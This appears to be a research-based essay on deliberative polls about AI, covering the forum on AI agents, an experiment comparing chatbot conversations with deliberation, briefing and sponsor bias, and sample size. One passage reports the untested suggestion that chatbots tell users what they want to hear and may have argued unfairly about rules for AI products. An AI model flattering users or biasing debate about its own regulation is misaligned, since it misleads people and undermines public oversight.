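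A month after the Colorado poll, the same lab gathered 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents, systems that plan and act for a user. Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash took part as industry partners. According to *People Shaping AI*, Stanford FSI's account of the event, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. During the deliberation, they were open to these riskier uses with safeguards, such as privacy protection or user approval before an agent completes an action.

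Participants changed the conditions they set for AI more than they moved for or against it. A simple poll question about "AI agents in finance" might not distinguish an agent that pays a bill without asking from one that prepares the payment for approval. Participants seem to have been cautious mainly because they wanted to keep control of decisions with serious consequences.

Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. People in both countries also preferred agents that adapt to their culture, as long as the agents ask about their customs instead of guessing from their location or language. Both accounts describe these results without giving percentages from before and after the discussions, so readers can't tell how much openness to riskier uses rose.

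The forum probably didn't create participants' preference for human approval, though it may have helped them explain and refine it. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports on an earlier international survey of more than a thousand people, whose findings fed into the forum. About eight in ten preferred agents that ask permission in high-stakes situations, even if this makes them slower. Among people who used AI daily at work, 94% wanted a person to step in when it makes a mistake.

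### Ten minutes with a language model

Deliberative polls are expensive, and many people now discuss politics with chatbots instead. Hewitt and colleagues tested whether these conversations move opinion in the same direction as deliberative polls do. They recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific and gave each person proposals on one of 12 topics from the four earlier deliberative polls. The 65 proposals covered subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbot behaviour.

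Participants rated the proposals from 0 to 10, talked to one of six language models, and rated them again. The researchers randomly assigned three-quarters of them to discuss the proposals and the rest to talk about travel. The conversations about policy lasted ten minutes on average. Afterwards, 44% of the participants who had discussed the proposals said the model had changed their views.

For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in support after people talked to a model with the average change in the original deliberative poll. The two were positively related for proposals on both American politics (p = 0.02) and chatbots (p = 0.01). Conversations with a model tended to increase support for the proposals that had gained support through deliberation. The researchers found no such relationship among people who had discussed travel.

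The models' effect on disagreement was different:

| Change, on a scale from 0 to 10 | Deliberative polls | Conversations with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinion (standard deviation) | −0.13 | +0.10 to +0.11 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | −0.31 | +0.03 (not significant) |

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear, whereas other citizens are more willing to disagree with them. They didn't test this explanation. The evidence that chatbots push people further apart is also weak, because the spread of opinions didn't increase significantly more than in the group that discussed travel (p = 0.07). It is safer to conclude that, unlike deliberation, the chatbot conversations didn't bring people closer together.

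The changes may be in a similar direction simply because both methods supply information. Someone who learns how ranked-choice voting works may come to like it, whether a briefing or a chatbot explained it. The models' training data may also have included the published briefings or results of the deliberative polls. Either way, changes in the same direction don't show that people changed their minds for the same reasons. Researchers would have to compare the reasons directly, perhaps by breaking the conversations into premises, as others have done with podcast interviews.

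Half of the topics were about chatbots, so the models helped shape opinions about rules for products like themselves. The control group makes it unlikely that merely using a chatbot caused the changes, but it can't show whether the models argued fairly. All six models influenced participants about equally, although participants rated GPT-5 markedly lower than the others on most qualities and rated DeepSeek V3.1 as accurate and enjoyable. If the models share a bias, comparing them with one another won't reveal it.

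### Who writes the briefing

The organisers of a deliberative poll can influence its result through the briefing material. In the AI Impacts polls, adding counterarguments after an argument seemed to reverse its effect, so even the order of a balanced text might matter. Hewitt and colleagues concede that experts can't choose the material from a completely neutral position.

Deliberative polls have some protection against this. Before the forum on AI agents, academics and non-profit organisations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing for balance and accuracy. Participants could also raise missing points in their groups and question the experts. But one of these organisations, the Collective Intelligence Project, also advised the forum and supplied it with survey findings, so it wasn't fully independent. Organisers could go further by randomly splitting the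 sample in two and giving each half a briefing written by different authors. If opinion in both halves moved in the same direction, readers would have more reason to trust the result.

A balanced briefing would be hardest to write on existential risk. Giving both sides equal space might suggest that their estimates deserve equal trust. If the briefing instead followed the majority view in a group of experts, the organizers would first have to justify their choice of group.

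### Who chooses the questions

Sponsors can influence a forum even more simply by deciding what it discusses. Stanford CDDRL's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, which announced the forum on AI agents, says the companies would gather feedback on questions the industry was considering. According to Meta, the guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. These questions assume that companies will build the agents, so a participant who thought they shouldn't would have had to challenge the premise of the discussion.

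*Big tech driven deliberative projects*, by Malkin and Alnemr, examines projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. Meta also worked with the Stanford lab on a 2023 forum about chatbots, which had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to Stanford CDDRL.

Public answers can still be useful when a company is involved in the forum. A company can act on what it learns about its own products much faster than a legislature can, and participants in the agents forum asked for approvals and disclosures that may slow those products down. The Colorado poll also shows that the same method can handle proposals for binding law. But a company can't credibly let the public decide whether to restrict it. Siu, who is associate director of the Stanford lab and has run company forums, argues in *Let the Public Govern AI* that policymakers should create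 institutions that encourage deliberation, and that the public deserves a role in writing the rules.

### Small samples

A representative sample of 503 people can be a better guide to public opinion than 10,068 self-selected comments, but small samples still limit what a deliberative poll can detect. In the Colorado poll, the margin of error for comparing participants with the control group would be about 9 points nationally and 18 points within Colorado if about half of each group supported a proposal at the end. Using each person's earlier answers would narrow these margins, but with only 52 Coloradans, the poll could still detect only large effects in the state. People selected at random can also decline to attend. Those willing to spend hours discussing AI may be more patient or more interested in politics than those who decline, even if they match the population in age and education.

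Software could make larger samples affordable. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) cites research in which participants on Stanford's online platform rated discussions with an AI moderator about as highly as those with a human one, including on whether the group had considered opposing arguments. These ratings reflect participants' impressions, and a pleasant discussion can still leave out important arguments. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* notes that the evidence that opinion is less polarised after deliberation on contested issues came from face-to-face meetings. When the topic is AI, using an AI moderator also creates a conflict of interest if it comes from a company with a stake in the result.

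### The missing forum on existential risk

These forums covered chatbots, agents, and automated decisions about things like jobs and housing, and none centred on existential risk. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* describes a more recent Stanford forum on wearable AI devices. Someone who wants to approve an agent's payments may have no view on whether a superintelligence would accept human control, so their answers in these forums can't be treated as an answer to that question.

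One defence is that citizens can deliberate more usefully about a product they might use next year than about a danger for which experts' probability estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred. This argument has some merit. Eight weeks of debate hardly changed the forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's participants, so a weekend's discussion is unlikely to produce a reliable probability of extinction.

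Citizens can decide what precautions they want without agreeing on how likely harm is. In a University of Maryland survey, 78% favoured letting the government audit AI systems already in use and requiring companies to fix any problems, almost the same share as in 2024. One respondent supported regulation because companies should make sure their systems work before release instead of reacting to flaws afterwards. This argument applies to a faulty hiring program, and even more strongly to a system whose first serious failure might be irreversible. A deliberative poll could present both cases, let sceptical and worried experts answer questions, and record whether participants' support for testing changed and which argument they gave for it.
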